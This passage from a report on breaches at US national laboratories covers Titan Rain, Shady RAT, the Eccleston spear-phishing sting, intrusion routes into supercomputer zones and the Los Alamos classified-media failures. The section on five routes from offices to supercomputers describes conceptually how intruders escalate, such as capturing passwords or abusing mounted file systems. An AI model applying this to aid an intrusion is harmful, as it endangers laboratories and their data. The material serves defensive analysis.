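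The dates for the Sandia breach also conflict. FCW's *Sandia backhacker wins $4.3 million judgment against Sandia Labs* (2007) cites court records saying that Carpenter started detecting attacks on the laboratory in 2002. Trial testimony covered attacks from Brazil, Italy and Romania as well as China, so the 2002 date may be unrelated to Titan Rain. Time placed the breach "several months" after September 2003, which suggests early 2004, and dated Carpenter's first discoveries about the group to March 2004.

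The introduction to the Computerwoche interview dates the breach to May 2004. Carpenter found the South Korean cache that month, so the writer may have confused the discovery with the break-in. The best estimate for the breach is early 2004.

### Carpenter's dismissal and the jury's award

Carpenter took the South Korean documents to his supervisors. By his account, they told him they cared only about Sandia's computers and forbade him to pass the information on. He gave it to contacts in Army intelligence anyway. Federal rules barred those officers from working with US civilians, so in October 2004 the Army referred him to the FBI, and he became a confidential informant.

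He had told his line supervisors that he was working with an outside agency but had not named it. Sandia's managers learned the full story when the FBI spoke to the laboratory's counterintelligence office, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Sandia Hacker Gets $4 Million* (2007). Less than three months later, in January 2005, they dismissed him for insubordination and for using Sandia's information outside the laboratory. He also lost his Q clearance.

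Sandia's managers had a serious case against Carpenter, who had used confidential information from his day job, disobeyed an instruction and entered foreign computers. US law forbids such entry whatever the motive. At trial, their lawyers argued that the laboratory had worried he might be breaking the law, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Verdicts* (2007). Time (2007) also attributed the managers' caution to the uncertain law on tracking attacks back to foreign servers.

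But the managers had apparently accepted similar methods before. Carpenter's reports on earlier cases described using intruders' credentials to enter machines in Brazil and China. He had sent such reports to Sandia's managers, the Inspector General's investigators and the department's incident response body. A Sandia memo from March 2004 told him and his colleagues to think like "World Class Hackers" and to retrieve the tools that attackers had used. This evidence supports Carpenter's case on the hacking more than on the sharing, since by his own account he had been directly ordered not to share.

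In February 2007 a jury in Albuquerque awarded the fired Sandia analyst $4.3 million in punitive damages, more than twice the $2 million his lawyers had requested. It added about $388,000 for lost pay, counselling and emotional distress. The jurors found that firing him had violated a public policy that favours reporting stolen security information to federal officials, according to the Associated Press' *Jury awards fired Sandia analyst $4.3 million* (2007).

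The jury forewoman, Alex Scott, criticised Sandia for lacking adequate policies on hacking and failing to document the dismissal process. Another juror objected to the behaviour of Bruce Held, the counterintelligence chief, who had told Carpenter that he would have "decapitated" one of his own employees for such work. Held received a reprimand and apologised in court.

The jury was not unanimous, but only 10 of its 13 members had to agree on each question. Elizabeth Bornholdt voted against holding Sandia liable because she thought Carpenter had not done all he could to get permission before going outside the laboratory. She still thought Sandia had been "lax" about following up when he mentioned an outside agency.

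The finding behind Carpenter's award was that Sandia had punished him for reporting a theft. It did not make it legal to enter the foreign machines, and the US Attorney's decision not to prosecute him did not settle the law either. One of his lawyers, Thad Guyer, therefore went too far in saying the award proved that Carpenter had been right to hack back. Sandia said it was considering an appeal.

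### From Guangdong to a government

Investigators attributing an intrusion have to establish where the intruder's machines are, who is using them and whom those people work for. Carpenter had good evidence only about the location. He had followed the chain of hijacked machines beyond the addresses in a victim's logs to routers that served a local network. Somebody elsewhere could still have controlled the computers behind those routers, though the volume of traffic makes that less likely.

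Round-the-clock activity suggests an organised, funded team. It also removes a common clue, because investigators often compare an intruder's active hours with office hours in the suspected country. Some of the 23,000 connections may have come from automated programs rather than people.

In 2005, US officials told Time that they did not know whether the Titan Rain spying was official, a private-sector job or the work of unrelated hackers. An analyst at a defense contractor, who had studied it since 2003, thought a state was behind it because it was so well organised and had gone on so long, but he said this was hard to prove. China's government dismissed the charges as "totally groundless". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Titan Rain* (2005) lists Chinese state-sponsored actors only as suspects.

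Some later summaries go further and name Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The security company Mandiant made the unit well known in February 2013 by identifying it as the most likely force behind a long series of attacks (Reuters' *Security group suspects Chinese military is behind hacking attacks*, 2013). Mandiant investigated attacks since 2006, published more than 3,000 indicators and profiled three people (eWeek's *Chinese Military Group Identified in Attacks on U.S. Networks*).

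The Sandia breach happened about two years before that period. The location doesn't match well either. Mandiant traced almost all of the group's connections to Shanghai, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *State role in cyberespionage campaign?*, and that is more than 1,000 kilometres from Guangdong. The unit could have been active earlier and used machines in another province, so these mismatches don't rule it out, but Mandiant's evidence against it doesn't concern Titan Rain.

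Proof that the Chinese army was responsible would not identify the unit either. Researchers have accused at least one other unit, Unit 78020, of spying on governments in Southeast Asia, according to Fortune's *Evidence of China's state-supported hacking grows* (2015).

Investigators identify intruders more reliably when they have several kinds of clue. Chinese organisations that blamed the US National Security Agency for an attack on a university relied on internet addresses, timing, keyboard input, human error and the tools used, according to SecurityWeek. Suppose an investigator who has only Chinese internet addresses to go on is 75% sure that the intruders are in China, which is odds of 3 to 1. If the malware also has traces of a Chinese keyboard, and these are four times as likely if the intruders are in China than if they are elsewhere, the odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%.

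These numbers are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the clues are independent. An intruder who picked Chinese servers to mislead investigators would probably fake the keyboard traces too, so the second clue would add little evidence.

### Operation Shady RAT

In March 2011, researchers at the security company McAfee found a server that intruders used to control infected computers, according to eWeek's *Huge Shady RAT Cyber-Attack Likely Targeted 'Thousands' More Victims*. That August, Alperovitch published a list of victims in *Revealed* and called the campaign Operation Shady RAT, where RAT stands for "remote access tool".

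The intruders used spear-phishing to install a program on unpatched computers. The program fetched web pages from their server that contained instructions hidden in code comments, which a browser does not display. The traffic therefore resembled ordinary browsing, but the server kept logs.

Alperovitch identified 71 victims from the logs. One was a US "Department of Energy Research Laboratory", where an intrusion began in July 2006 and lasted three months. He did not name the laboratory, and the date does not match any of the main public cases at the laboratories. He thought most victims had since removed the infections, but did not know whether they had understood how serious the infections were.

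A web server's log normally records the time of each request, the page requested and the internet address it came from. An investigator can look up who owns the address, which is easy for an organisation with its own block of addresses but difficult for a small company that borrows one from its internet provider. Many victims in the logs remained unidentified for lack of information. McAfee also later concluded that a South Korean government agency it had counted as a victim was probably not one.

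A whole organisation may share one public address, so the address often reveals little about the individual computer. A record like this might not show whether the intruders reached a payroll clerk's desktop or a scientist's workstation connected to a supercomputer. It also would not list stolen files unless they passed through the same server in a form that the log captured. Alperovitch did not report what the intruders took from the laboratory.

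The July date is uncertain too. The logs began in mid-2006, and four of the seven victims listed for that year have a July start, against three for the remaining five months, so some of the July intrusions had probably begun earlier. Alperovitch warned that the logs did not capture all the intruders' activity, and the intruders may have had other control servers. The three months recorded for the laboratory are therefore best treated as a minimum.

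The list of victims was more useful as evidence of the intruders' aims. Breaking into the laboratory alone would have suggested that they wanted technology, but they had also broken into national Olympic committees and the World Anti-Doping Agency. Scientific American's *No Hactivism Here* reported that Alperovitch thought a state might be responsible, since those targets offered little commercial benefit, but that he did not name a country.

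Others suspected China, but the Chinese embassy in Washington denied it. Charette pointed out in *Shady RAT Gnaws into 70+ Organizations During Past 5 Years* that none of the victims were Chinese. This is weak evidence of Chinese involvement, because 49 of the 71 victims were in the United States and McAfee's list of countries does not include France or Russia either.

McAfee sold protection against such attacks, so it had a commercial reason to make the threat look large. Alperovitch's guess that there were thousands of targets in total deserves more caution than his count from the logs. But outsiders can't check most of the count either, because he withheld most of the names.

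### The sting against Charles Eccleston

Charles Eccleston had worked for the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that regulates civilian nuclear power. The NRC dismissed him in 2010, and he moved to the Philippines. In 2013 he walked into a foreign embassy in Manila and offered to sell more than 5,000 email accounts at a US energy agency for $18,800. He said he would try China, Iran or Venezuela if that country did not want them.

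The FBI learned of the offer and sent undercover employees who posed as the country's representatives. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Employee Sentenced to Prison* describes what followed:

1. In November 2013, Eccleston showed one of them a list of about 5,000 NRC email addresses. The FBI paid him $5,000 for about 1,200 of them, which turned out to be publicly available, and $2,000 for travel.
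2. In June 2014, he told a second undercover employee that he had a list of 30,000 Department of Energy accounts, and offered to write spear-phishing emails. He received another $2,000 for travel.
3. Over the following months, he chose nuclear energy conferences as bait and drafted emails advertising them.
4. On 15 January 2015, he sent about 80 department employees an email with a link that he believed carried a virus. The FBI had supplied the link, and it was harmless.

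Some recipients worked at laboratories associated with nuclear materials. Eccleston expected about $80,000 for sending the emails, or roughly $1,000 each. Philippine authorities detained him in Manila on 27 March 2015 and deported him to the United States.

He pleaded guilty in February 2016 to attempted unauthorised access and intentional damage to a protected computer. He faced 24 to 30 months in prison, according to SC Media's *Former DOE staffer nailed for attempting spearphishing attack*. A judge sentenced him to 18 months on 11 April, according to Federal Times' *Former fed gets 18 months for spear phishing colleagues* (2016), and ordered him to forfeit the $9,000 the FBI had paid him.

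Eccleston never had the access he advertised. The email addresses he sold were public, and the FBI had invented the malware. His real advantage was his knowledge of the field, which helped him choose conferences his targets might want to attend. The intruders who emailed Oak Ridge's staff in 2007 also used a conference as bait.

The Justice Department did not report how many people clicked. At the infection rate from Oak Ridge in 2011, which is only a rough guide, 80 emails with working malware would have had about a 26% chance of infecting at least one machine. Eccleston, who had failed to sell public email addresses, had no such malware, but he might have had a reasonable chance of success if a real foreign service had supplied the link.

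### What each method can prove

| Method | Good evidence of | Little or no evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Following intruders into their machines (Titan Rain) | Which files they stored and the route the data took | Their identities and employer |
| Reading a control server's logs (Shady RAT) | Which organisations had infected computers, and roughly when | What they lost |
| Undercover investigation (Eccleston) | Who acted and what he intended | Whether a real attack would have worked |

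Eccleston's guilty plea makes his the firmest attribution of the three, but his case was unusually easy for the FBI because it knew who he was before he emailed the department's staff, and he came to meetings. Investigators have no such opportunity with a team that stays in its own country. Prosecutors can still charge its members, as they did in May 2014 with five officers of the Chinese army, but those charges remain allegations until a court tests them. *The PLA General Staff Department Third Department Second Bureau* describes the indictment.

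None of these methods reveals how far an intruder got inside a laboratory, so investigators need the laboratory's own records. McAfee's logs could help them search those records. If the laboratory knew the control server's address, its staff could check their firewall records for every computer that had contacted the server, but only if they still had the records from 2006 five years later.

### Entering an attacker's machines

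Carpenter's work is the best argument for letting defenders hack back. He found documents belonging to organisations that may not have known they had lost them. He also said Sandia could defend its networks better because of what he had learned in earlier cases. Administrators can use a recovered password file, for example, to identify which passwords to change.

Speed also matters because intruders can empty a storage server at any time. The FBI would have needed high-level approval from diplomats and the Justice Department to do what he did. One of his FBI contacts told him his information was going to eight open cases.

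The objections are stronger for a private employee than for a government agency. The server in South Korea was probably a hijacked machine, in which case Carpenter intruded on another victim by entering it. Someone who enters a machine carelessly can also alert the intruders and spoil an official investigation. Carpenter changed the software on the Guangdong router, which would have given a defense lawyer grounds to question any evidence from it. He also copied stolen military files while working from his home office, which presumably put more sensitive data outside any protected network.

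Carpenter's tracking also carried a diplomatic risk. He worked for a US nuclear weapons laboratory, so if an investigator in China had found the program on the router and traced it to him, Chinese officials could reasonably have taken his work for an American government operation.

On balance, a laboratory should not let its analysts enter other people's machines on their own authority. Much of the benefit came from finding the stolen files and telling their owners, and investigators can sometimes do that lawfully by asking the server's owner or the local police for access. Asking takes longer, so the files may be gone by then, and it is unlikely to work if the server's owner is helping the intruders.

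Sandia's managers could have forbidden the hacking and still passed on what Carpenter had already found. He testified that he had asked for a way to share those findings. A laboratory needs to decide beforehand who will warn other organisations when their stolen files turn up, because the analyst who finds them may otherwise make that decision alone.

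## How far intruders got towards the supercomputers

An intruder who reaches a supercomputer usually reaches only one part of it. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a supercomputer into four zones and analyses the threats to each. It is guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for US federal agencies, and staff from Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Sandia helped write it.

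NIST then adapted its general catalogue of security controls to supercomputers. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, a public draft (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), specified who should be able to enter each zone. The final version, published in May 2026, adapts 60 controls (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026).

| Zone | Contents | Who may enter | Main threats |
|---|---|---|---|
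| Access | Login nodes, file transfer nodes, web portals | All users and administrators | Guessed or stolen passwords, hijacked sessions, flaws in web servers |
| Management | Servers for accounts, settings, job scheduling and logs | Administrators | Malicious logins, takeover of programs with special rights |
| Computing | The nodes that run jobs | Administrators, and users on the nodes assigned to their jobs | Leaks between users who share nodes, faulty or malicious software |
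| Storage | File systems for users' data | Administrators; users open their files from other zones | Deletion, corruption or false data, mishandled files |

Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks, and in this model the laboratory's own office network counts as outside. A login from the payroll office should therefore go through the same checks as a login from outside the laboratory.

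The barriers between the zones can be much weaker than the one at the entrance. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on the configuration, an intruder with root (full administrator's control of a Unix machine) on one compute node may effectively have root on every system in the zones. The draft controls let a user who has passed a two-factor check at the entrance move between nodes without another check. The draft also says that encrypting traffic inside the supercomputer may not be practical. Both concessions are made for speed, and they make protecting the entrance more important.

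NIST's standards do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of them approve, so the managers of a classified machine like El Capitan may follow different rules.

### Five routes from the offices

The simplest route is to log in as a scientist. NERSC, Berkeley's supercomputing centre, tells its users that its most common security incidents are account compromises through stolen credentials. These are hard to avoid with so many users. If each of 11,000 users had a one in a thousand chance of having their password stolen in a given year, about 11 would be stolen, many of them from university computers that the centre's staff don't control.

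The intruder then has an ordinary account and tries to gain more access. According to NERSC, he can read the file listing the other machines the user has connected to and try the same credentials there. If he gains root access, he can replace the program that handles logins with one that records other people's passwords. One-time codes make a recorded password useless on its own, but they don't stop an intruder from using a session a scientist has already opened.

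An intruder who infects an administrator's workstation can use it to reach the management zone. Guo and colleagues describe administrators logging in to the access zone and then going through a bastion host (a guarded relay machine) or a separate VPN. The intruder can wait until the administrator has completed these steps and then send commands from the same workstation. The draft controls keep administrators' paths separate from users' paths, which makes it harder for an intruder on a login node to intercept an administrator's password, but they don't make the workstation safer. A laboratory could give each administrator a second computer, without email or a web browser, for work in the management zone.

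An intruder who controls a shared identity server could get into all four zones. Guo and colleagues put the supercomputer's login server in its management zone, but a laboratory might prefer to use the office directory so that staff need only one account. An intruder who controls that directory can reset a scientist's password or add himself to the list of people with supercomputer accounts. He still needs a token if a separate server checks the one-time codes, but he may be able to issue himself a smartcard if the office domain also issues those.

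Other computers can mount a supercomputer's file system, which means attaching it as if it were a local disk. The operating system of the computer that mounts it usually enforces the file permissions. If a laboratory let an office graphics workstation mount the file system directly, an intruder with root on that workstation could therefore pose as any user. Guo and colleagues warn that the intruder would have complete control of all the data.

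An intruder could also alter a program in a scientist's directory. The next time she ran it, his code would run on the compute nodes, although he had never logged in to the supercomputer. The laboratory can reduce this risk by sharing files only through a protocol that checks each user's identity. The intruder would then be able to access only the files of people whose logins he had stolen.

Removable media can carry malware into any zone, including one behind an air gap. Hartman cites Stuxnet, malware that could spread on removable storage and probably targeted a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. It destroyed an estimated 1,000 centrifuges, altering their speed while operators saw normal readings. This kind of sabotage only requires the malware to get in, but to steal data across an air gap, an intruder also needs someone to carry a device back out and connect it to a machine the intruder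 can reach.

### The four best-documented breaches

In this table, "not disclosed" means that the laboratory's public accounts do not give the answer.

| Breach | Entry | Highest privilege reached | Dwell time | What staff cut off | Public evidence of access to research systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, April 2011 | Phishing email and browser flaw | One employee's elevated rights on several computers | 4 days | Staff web access and outside email; the accelerator's control network | None; officials said the supercomputers were unaffected |
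| Pacific Northwest, July 2011 | Public web server; phishing of a partner | Control of a root domain controller | Weeks through the web server; not disclosed for the partner | Internet, email and voicemail | Not disclosed |
| Jefferson, May–June 2011 | Two public web servers | Domain administrator | 37 days | All internet access except email and limited access to physics clusters | Not disclosed |
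| Idaho, 2020 | Internet-facing application with a default password | Not disclosed | Up to 24 hours | The whole DMZ | Not disclosed |

None of these accounts describes an intruder reaching a supercomputer, but only Oak Ridge's officials addressed the question directly. The other three labs neither confirmed nor denied it. The intruders at Pacific Northwest and Jefferson had also gained enough control over office logins that they could have got into a supercomputer if it relied on the same servers.

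The systems that staff left connected are indirect evidence of which ones they thought were clean. Hicks (2012), in *ORNL Minimal Internet Experience*, told network managers from other laboratories that Oak Ridge "did not disconnect from the Internet". Staff lost email and web access, but some projects remained accessible, and the breach did not affect the main supercomputing centre or a second centre for climate research. But Hartman wrote that the laboratory had disconnected its network.

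Hicks is probably more reliable on this point, because her talk was about the laboratory's outside connections, while Hartman worked on the accelerator. If she is right, outside users could probably still reach Jaguar during the 16 days when office staff had no internet. Managers probably would not have allowed this if they had thought the intruders were on Jaguar.

Jefferson's staff were more cautious. According to two accounts, they reopened the physics clusters only to selected outsiders. Morris and Kowalski reported limited access from 1 July. Jefferson Lab's (2012) review of the project that bought some of the clusters gave a slightly different order of events, in which the laboratory closed everything except email and later let approved hosts connect.

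Pacific Northwest had no internet access on 12 July, when its chief information officer, Jerry Johnson, hoped to restore the remaining services within two days, according to Route Fifty's *Hack of Energy’s Pacific Northwest lab exploited zero-day vulnerability* (2011). Staff who did not yet know which systems were clean would probably disconnect that broadly, but so would a careful laboratory that had lost a domain controller. The disconnection is therefore very weak evidence that the intruders had reached research systems.

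### If separation stopped the intruders

Firewalls and separate logins may have kept the intruders out of the supercomputers. If so, the laboratories' records should contain failed attempts, such as connections from infected office machines that a firewall refused, or logins that lacked a one-time code. Staff should also have been satisfied afterwards with the boundary between office and research systems.

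Nobody has published evidence that intruders tried and failed to reach the supercomputers in any of the four cases, and Oak Ridge's staff were not satisfied with how the laboratory separated its systems. Hicks listed "insufficient segregation" first among the lessons. She said it was lacking between business and research, and also mentioned separation within research, infrastructure and privileged credentials. The supercomputing centres could have been better separated than other research systems, which would be consistent with her report that they were unaffected. But her criticism weakens the case that separation worked across the laboratory as a whole.

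Jefferson's experience was also mixed. Staff there thought segmentation had worked, but the shared Windows logins provided a way around it. Nobody has reported that the intruders used the accelerator network's passwordless account, which had full rights. If they did leave such an easy target alone, segmentation was not the reason.

### If the intruders wanted documents and email

Intruders who want documents are likely to stop in the office network, even when they could go further. They are likely to take small files about projects and people, and to behave much the same at a laboratory with no supercomputer.

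The Oak Ridge intruders took at most about a gigabyte. The Jefferson intruders were copying data out within two days of gaining control of the Windows logins, which left them little time to explore the clusters. The Titan Rain and Cold River intruders also went after documents and email.

Jefferson's staff thought their intruders wanted scientific and technical information. Silicon UK reported that Johnson told a television station that Pacific Northwest's attackers were "looking for intellectual property or national security secrets". Intruders can find such information in office documents as well as on research systems.

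What intruders took may also not show everything they wanted, because they could take only what they reached. Given another month, the intruders at Jefferson might have moved on to the clusters.

In May 2020, attackers used compromised credentials for SSH, the standard program for encrypted remote logins, to get into computing centres across Europe. Lafayette's *Monitoring HPC Systems Against Compromised SSH* lists the supercomputers ARCHER in Edinburgh and Hawk in Stuttgart, along with several systems at Jülich, among the targets. NERSC's stolen accounts are evidence that intruders also use stolen logins to get onto supercomputers at a US national laboratory. But no public account of these four breaches describes an intruder moving from office systems to a supercomputer.

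### If access went undetected or unpublished

Access that goes undetected at first should come to light later, when an outsider finds stolen files or reads the logs of an intruder's server. It should also be more common where monitoring is weak, and supercomputers are difficult to monitor. Existing malware scanners are too slow for file systems that hold petabytes, and Guo and colleagues consider it unreasonable to install forensic tools on every node. The draft controls give logging the highest priority in the management zone, then in the access zone, and a lower priority in the storage and computing zones.

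These priorities make sense if intruders have to log in through the access zone. But an intruder who altered a program on shared storage would bypass that zone, and the altered code would run where staff keep the fewest records. Finding no trace of an intruder is therefore weaker evidence against a breach on a supercomputer than on an office desktop.

Monitoring was a known problem at NERSC around the time of the 2011 breaches. In *Local System Security via SSHD Instrumentation*, Campbell described a centre with 4,000 users who logged in mainly with passwords, and admitted to "no clear idea what our users are really doing". The centre responded by modifying the SSH program on its own machines. NERSC warns users that its intrusion detection system records and analyses most of their keystrokes and whatever its systems display on their screens. A firewall cannot distinguish an intruder with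 a valid login from a scientist, but the intruder may type commands that few scientists would use.

If laboratories detected access and kept it quiet, we would expect their statements about research systems to be vague and the details to emerge later from prosecutors or official inquiries. The silence about Idaho and Pacific Northwest is consistent with this, as is McGuckin's warning to his audience that he could not publish many aspects of the Jefferson case. But a laboratory may also have been silent because it had nothing to report, or a speaker because he was discussing something else.

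The more likely a laboratory is to announce that intruders reached a research system, the more its silence suggests that they did not. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% suspicion that intruders reached one. If the laboratory had a 90% chance of announcing it, its silence lowers the suspicion to about 2% (0.02 ÷ 0.82). If the chance was only 10%, the suspicion falls to about 18% (0.18 ÷ 0.98). These figures are invented, but the second case is probably closer to Idaho, whose head of cybersecurity spoke publicly about the breach only years later.

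The intruders at Oak Ridge probably did not reach Jaguar. Officials said early on that they had not, Hicks repeated this to fellow specialists nine months later, and the centre apparently stayed connected. For Jefferson, the most likely explanation is that the intruders were interested in files and had full control only briefly, though they may have reached the clusters. The public record for Pacific Northwest and Idaho is too limited to choose between the explanations. The laboratories could settle much of this by disclosing whether infected office machines had tried to connect to research systems.

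### When the supercomputer is worth more than the offices

Intruders may have had little reason to go beyond the office computers to the supercomputers. For example, a hypothetical materials scientist at an open-science laboratory might write a short input file on her office computer and use it to generate a petabyte of data on the supercomputer. She then reduces the data to six graphs for a draft paper, which she also keeps on her office computer. A thief would need more than nine days to copy the petabyte over a ten-gigabit link, even with no other traffic, but less than a second to copy the draft, which also includes an explanation of the data.

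Her office computer also holds things she will never publish, such as a company's confidential designs, unfunded proposals and emails about colleagues. Much of what is on the supercomputer has little lasting value. Under the draft controls, centres may choose not to back up intermediate results, because these change often and "have little innate value".

The comparison reverses when the supercomputer holds something small, secret and expensive to reproduce. The clearest example is simulation codes for nuclear weapons, which the weapons laboratories keep on classified machines. Unclassified machines can also hold valuable files, such as the export-controlled data allowed on Jaguar and in Livermore's open facility.

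A trained AI model is another example, and the final NIST overlay lists safeguarding AI models among the reasons to secure these systems. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes. An intruder could copy that product of months of computing over the same ten-gigabit link in about 27 minutes.

Guo and colleagues note that many centres do not back up users' data by default and leave users to keep their own copies. An intruder intent on sabotage could therefore destroy months of work by deleting an open-science project's files, even if he had no reason to steal them.

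## What official inquiries found about lost disks and late reporting

Laboratory managers find it harder to refuse questions from a congressional committee or the department's Inspector General than from a reporter, and such inquiries produced detailed accounts of three failures between 2004 and 2006. Two happened at Los Alamos and involved classified data on storage media small enough to carry in a pocket. The third was a theft of personal records from an NNSA office in Albuquerque. The Secretary of Energy learned of it about ten months after staff detected it.

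### How Los Alamos counted its disks

Staff at Los Alamos kept much of their classified data on CDs, other disks and removable hard drives, which the Department of Energy calls classified removable electronic media. Anyone with access to one could carry it out, so staff logged each item by bar code in an inventory. The University of California, which ran the laboratory, required a count at least once a year and a report of anything missing.

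GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) states that Los Alamos had more than 80,000 pieces in late 2003. Livermore reported about 15,000 to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General that year.

An inventory of that size produces false alarms even if nobody steals anything. If clerks make a mistake each year in the records of one piece in 10,000, about eight of the 80,000 pieces will seem to be missing each year, and at first each case will look the same as a theft. In December 2003 the laboratory lost track of ten disks that staff may have destroyed without logging it (Los Angeles Times, *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*). Five months later, staff taking inventory could not find another item that was due for destruction (Los Angeles Times, *Classified Disk Is Missing at Arms Lab*).

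### Two disks that never existed

On 7 July 2004, staff reported two more disks missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. The laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, stopped all work with removable media on 15 July and almost all other work the next day.

The disks were only part of the reason for the halt. Laboratory officials told GAO that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. The laboratory had also recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal 2002.

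By mid-August, news reports citing an FBI investigation claimed that the disks had never existed, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). The department confirmed this in January 2005. Its investigators concluded that someone had recorded bar codes for two disks that were never made, and the FBI agreed (SecurityInfoWatch's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released*). A clerk could easily make such an error by, for example, reserving two bar codes for backup copies that a scientist then decides not to make.

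A physical count should have exposed the empty entries, but Nanos told a House hearing that somebody had signed an inventory sheet listing the disks without anyone counting them. The laboratory said it might have solved the mystery quickly if the disks had been counted, and it dismissed two employees, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*.

On 23 July the deputy secretary ordered every site that used such media, including those outside Los Alamos, to stop using them until it had completed an inventory. NNSA (2004) announced that the inventory at its own offices in Albuquerque had revealed a discrepancy involving three electronic copies of a classified document.

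### The length and cost of the halt

The halt officially lasted 315 days, until 27 May 2005, but most of the laboratory was back at work much sooner. Managers had divided its work into 384 activities and classed 341 of them as low risk, including administration and unclassified computing. All 341 had permission to resume by 18 August 2004. The 18 most hazardous activities, which included work with classified media, mostly resumed between October 2004 and February 2005.

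The laboratory put the cost at $121 million, and NNSA calculated an upper limit of $370 million. GAO attributed the difference to two choices about what to count.

| Cost (millions of dollars) | Laboratory's estimate | NNSA's upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for research programs | 74 | 196 |
| Support costs | 23 | 154 |
| Materials, subcontractors and other | 24 | 20 |
| Total | 121 | 370 |

About half of the gap comes from how the laboratory and NNSA counted employees who had partly returned to work. GAO gave the example of a unit with a daily payroll of $10,000 that spends 10% of its time on high-risk work. If only that work was still on hold, the laboratory would count $1,000 a day and NNSA would count the full $10,000. The rest of the gap is mostly support costs, because the laboratory left out administrators who had resumed work but were supporting activities that were still suspended.

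GAO concluded that neither the laboratory's estimate nor NNSA's was accurate, because the laboratory had not asked staff to record the time they spent on the halt. Including the missing support costs would have raised the laboratory's estimate to about $155 million, and NNSA accepted that its own figure was too high. The true cost was therefore probably between $155 million and $370 million. Neither estimate includes the cost of later fixing 3,047 less urgent problems that staff found during their reviews.

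Almost all the laboratory's programs had caught up by the end of fiscal 2005. But Pantex, a plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, finished safety analyses for two weapons late, one by three months and the other by six, mainly because staff could not use the disks that held the data.

### The penalty on the university

NNSA paid the university $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million management fee for the year, the largest fee cut it had ever imposed on a national laboratory, according to CBS News. The difference matches the $5.8 million cut reported in AFP's *US admits 'missing' disks that triggered Los Alamos purge never existed* (2005), but not the $5.1 million reported in the Los Angeles Times' *A Slew of Safety, Security Weaknesses Found at Los Alamos* (2005). The fee normally consisted of a flat $3.5 million and up to $5.2 million for performance, according to The Spokesman-Review,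 so the university lost the equivalent of the whole performance payment and some of the flat fee.

The cut was less than 5% of even the lower estimate of the halt's cost. NNSA also proposed to refuse $14.3 million of the university's claimed costs, including $8 million in pay for the first two days. The two sides were still negotiating in November 2005. Two senior Republicans supported the decision to stop work but objected to taxpayers paying for it, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses Say*.

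Linton Brooks, the head of NNSA, called the weaknesses "absolutely unacceptable" even though no disk was missing. His criticism was reasonable, because staff who could not tell whether a disk was lost or had never existed would have had the same trouble recognizing a real theft.

### Fewer disks, and computers without them

Los Alamos responded partly by reducing the number of pieces it had to count. Staff had already cut the total from over 80,000 to about 35,000 by moving data to secure networks and destroying the originals. During the halt they cut it to 20,000 and put the remaining pieces in 20 libraries, where security specialists counted them every day. At the error rate assumed above, 20,000 pieces would produce two false alarms a year instead of eight. The laboratory hoped to get below 5,000 by extending its classified network.

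The department was also replacing classified workstations with diskless ones, which load their programs and files from a central server, so users have no disks to lose. Brooks told a House subcommittee in June 2006 that about 45% of the department's classified workstations had no disks, and that the conversion would finish by the end of 2008 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Cyber Security Challenges at the Department of Energy*, 2006).

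Diskless workstations would have prevented many of the problems of 2004, but they don't stop somebody from plugging in their own storage device. Some Los Alamos staff recognised this in emails about diskless computers in March and April 2006. One wrote that somebody could easily connect a recording device to an open port and copy data. NNSA's office at Los Alamos received copies of the emails.

### A flash drive at a former worker's home

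On 17 October 2006 police in Los Alamos searched the home of a woman who had worked for one of the laboratory's subcontractors. According to AP's *Security has major flaws*, they were investigating drugs but found a flash drive with images of classified documents and several hundred pages with classified markings. The Secretary asked the Inspector General, Gregory Friedman, to find out how the material had left the laboratory.

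Friedman explained in *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* that the worker's job had been to scan classified documents for a searchable archive. She worked in one of the laboratory's 139 vault-type rooms, which are secured rooms where staff can keep classified material in the open. Her project ended in August 2006, two months before the search.

She apparently copied files by plugging the flash drive into one of the classified computers. The USB and FireWire ports on those computers were not blocked or sealed, although elsewhere at the laboratory staff had covered ports with tape that shows tampering or switched them off in software. The computers stood in lockable racks, which the laboratory had bought after a security failure in 2002. Managers later decided that racks inside vaults did not need locks, because the computers in them held no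 removable media. Staff routinely reached into the open racks to restart machines, so her colleagues would not have been surprised to see her there.

The paper copies probably came from a high-speed printer on the classified network. Her job did not require printing, but the room's security officer gave every user access to the printer. Colleagues told investigators that the room was too noisy to hear the printer running.

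Several people could have noticed these weaknesses:

- The security officers for the room also administered its computers, so they were approving their own work. With about 80% of the laboratory's organisations reporting, 62% of the people identified could be in the same position.
- The officer above them was responsible for a network spread over 22 square miles, with about 150 active users. He or she rarely visited the room and did not know about the scanning project.
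- A team that tested the room's security plan in June 2006 missed the open ports.
- NNSA's local office had the equivalent of one and a half people to review the contractor's systems, and they did not visit them. The department's independent inspectors normally came every two years but had not completed an inspection for about four.

Los Alamos National Security, the contractor that had taken over the laboratory in June 2006, told Friedman that it had inherited weak computer security and lacked the money to fix it quickly. Three weeks before the police search, the directors of all three weapons laboratories had warned that a planned 30% cut in computer security funding would endanger classified systems. More money might have paid for more inspectors, but locking the racks would have cost very little, and laboratory officials agreed that it could have prevented the copying.

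Friedman blamed the worker's violations most but thought weak controls had created the opportunity. After the discovery, managers reported that they had secured almost all the vulnerable ports, collected the flash drives and ordered staff to lock the racks. Two years later, his office found similar problems in how the department approved its classified systems and warned that the department "could be at risk for similar diversions", according to Government Executive's *Energy told to tighten cybersecurity policies* (2008).

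### How a person crosses an air gap

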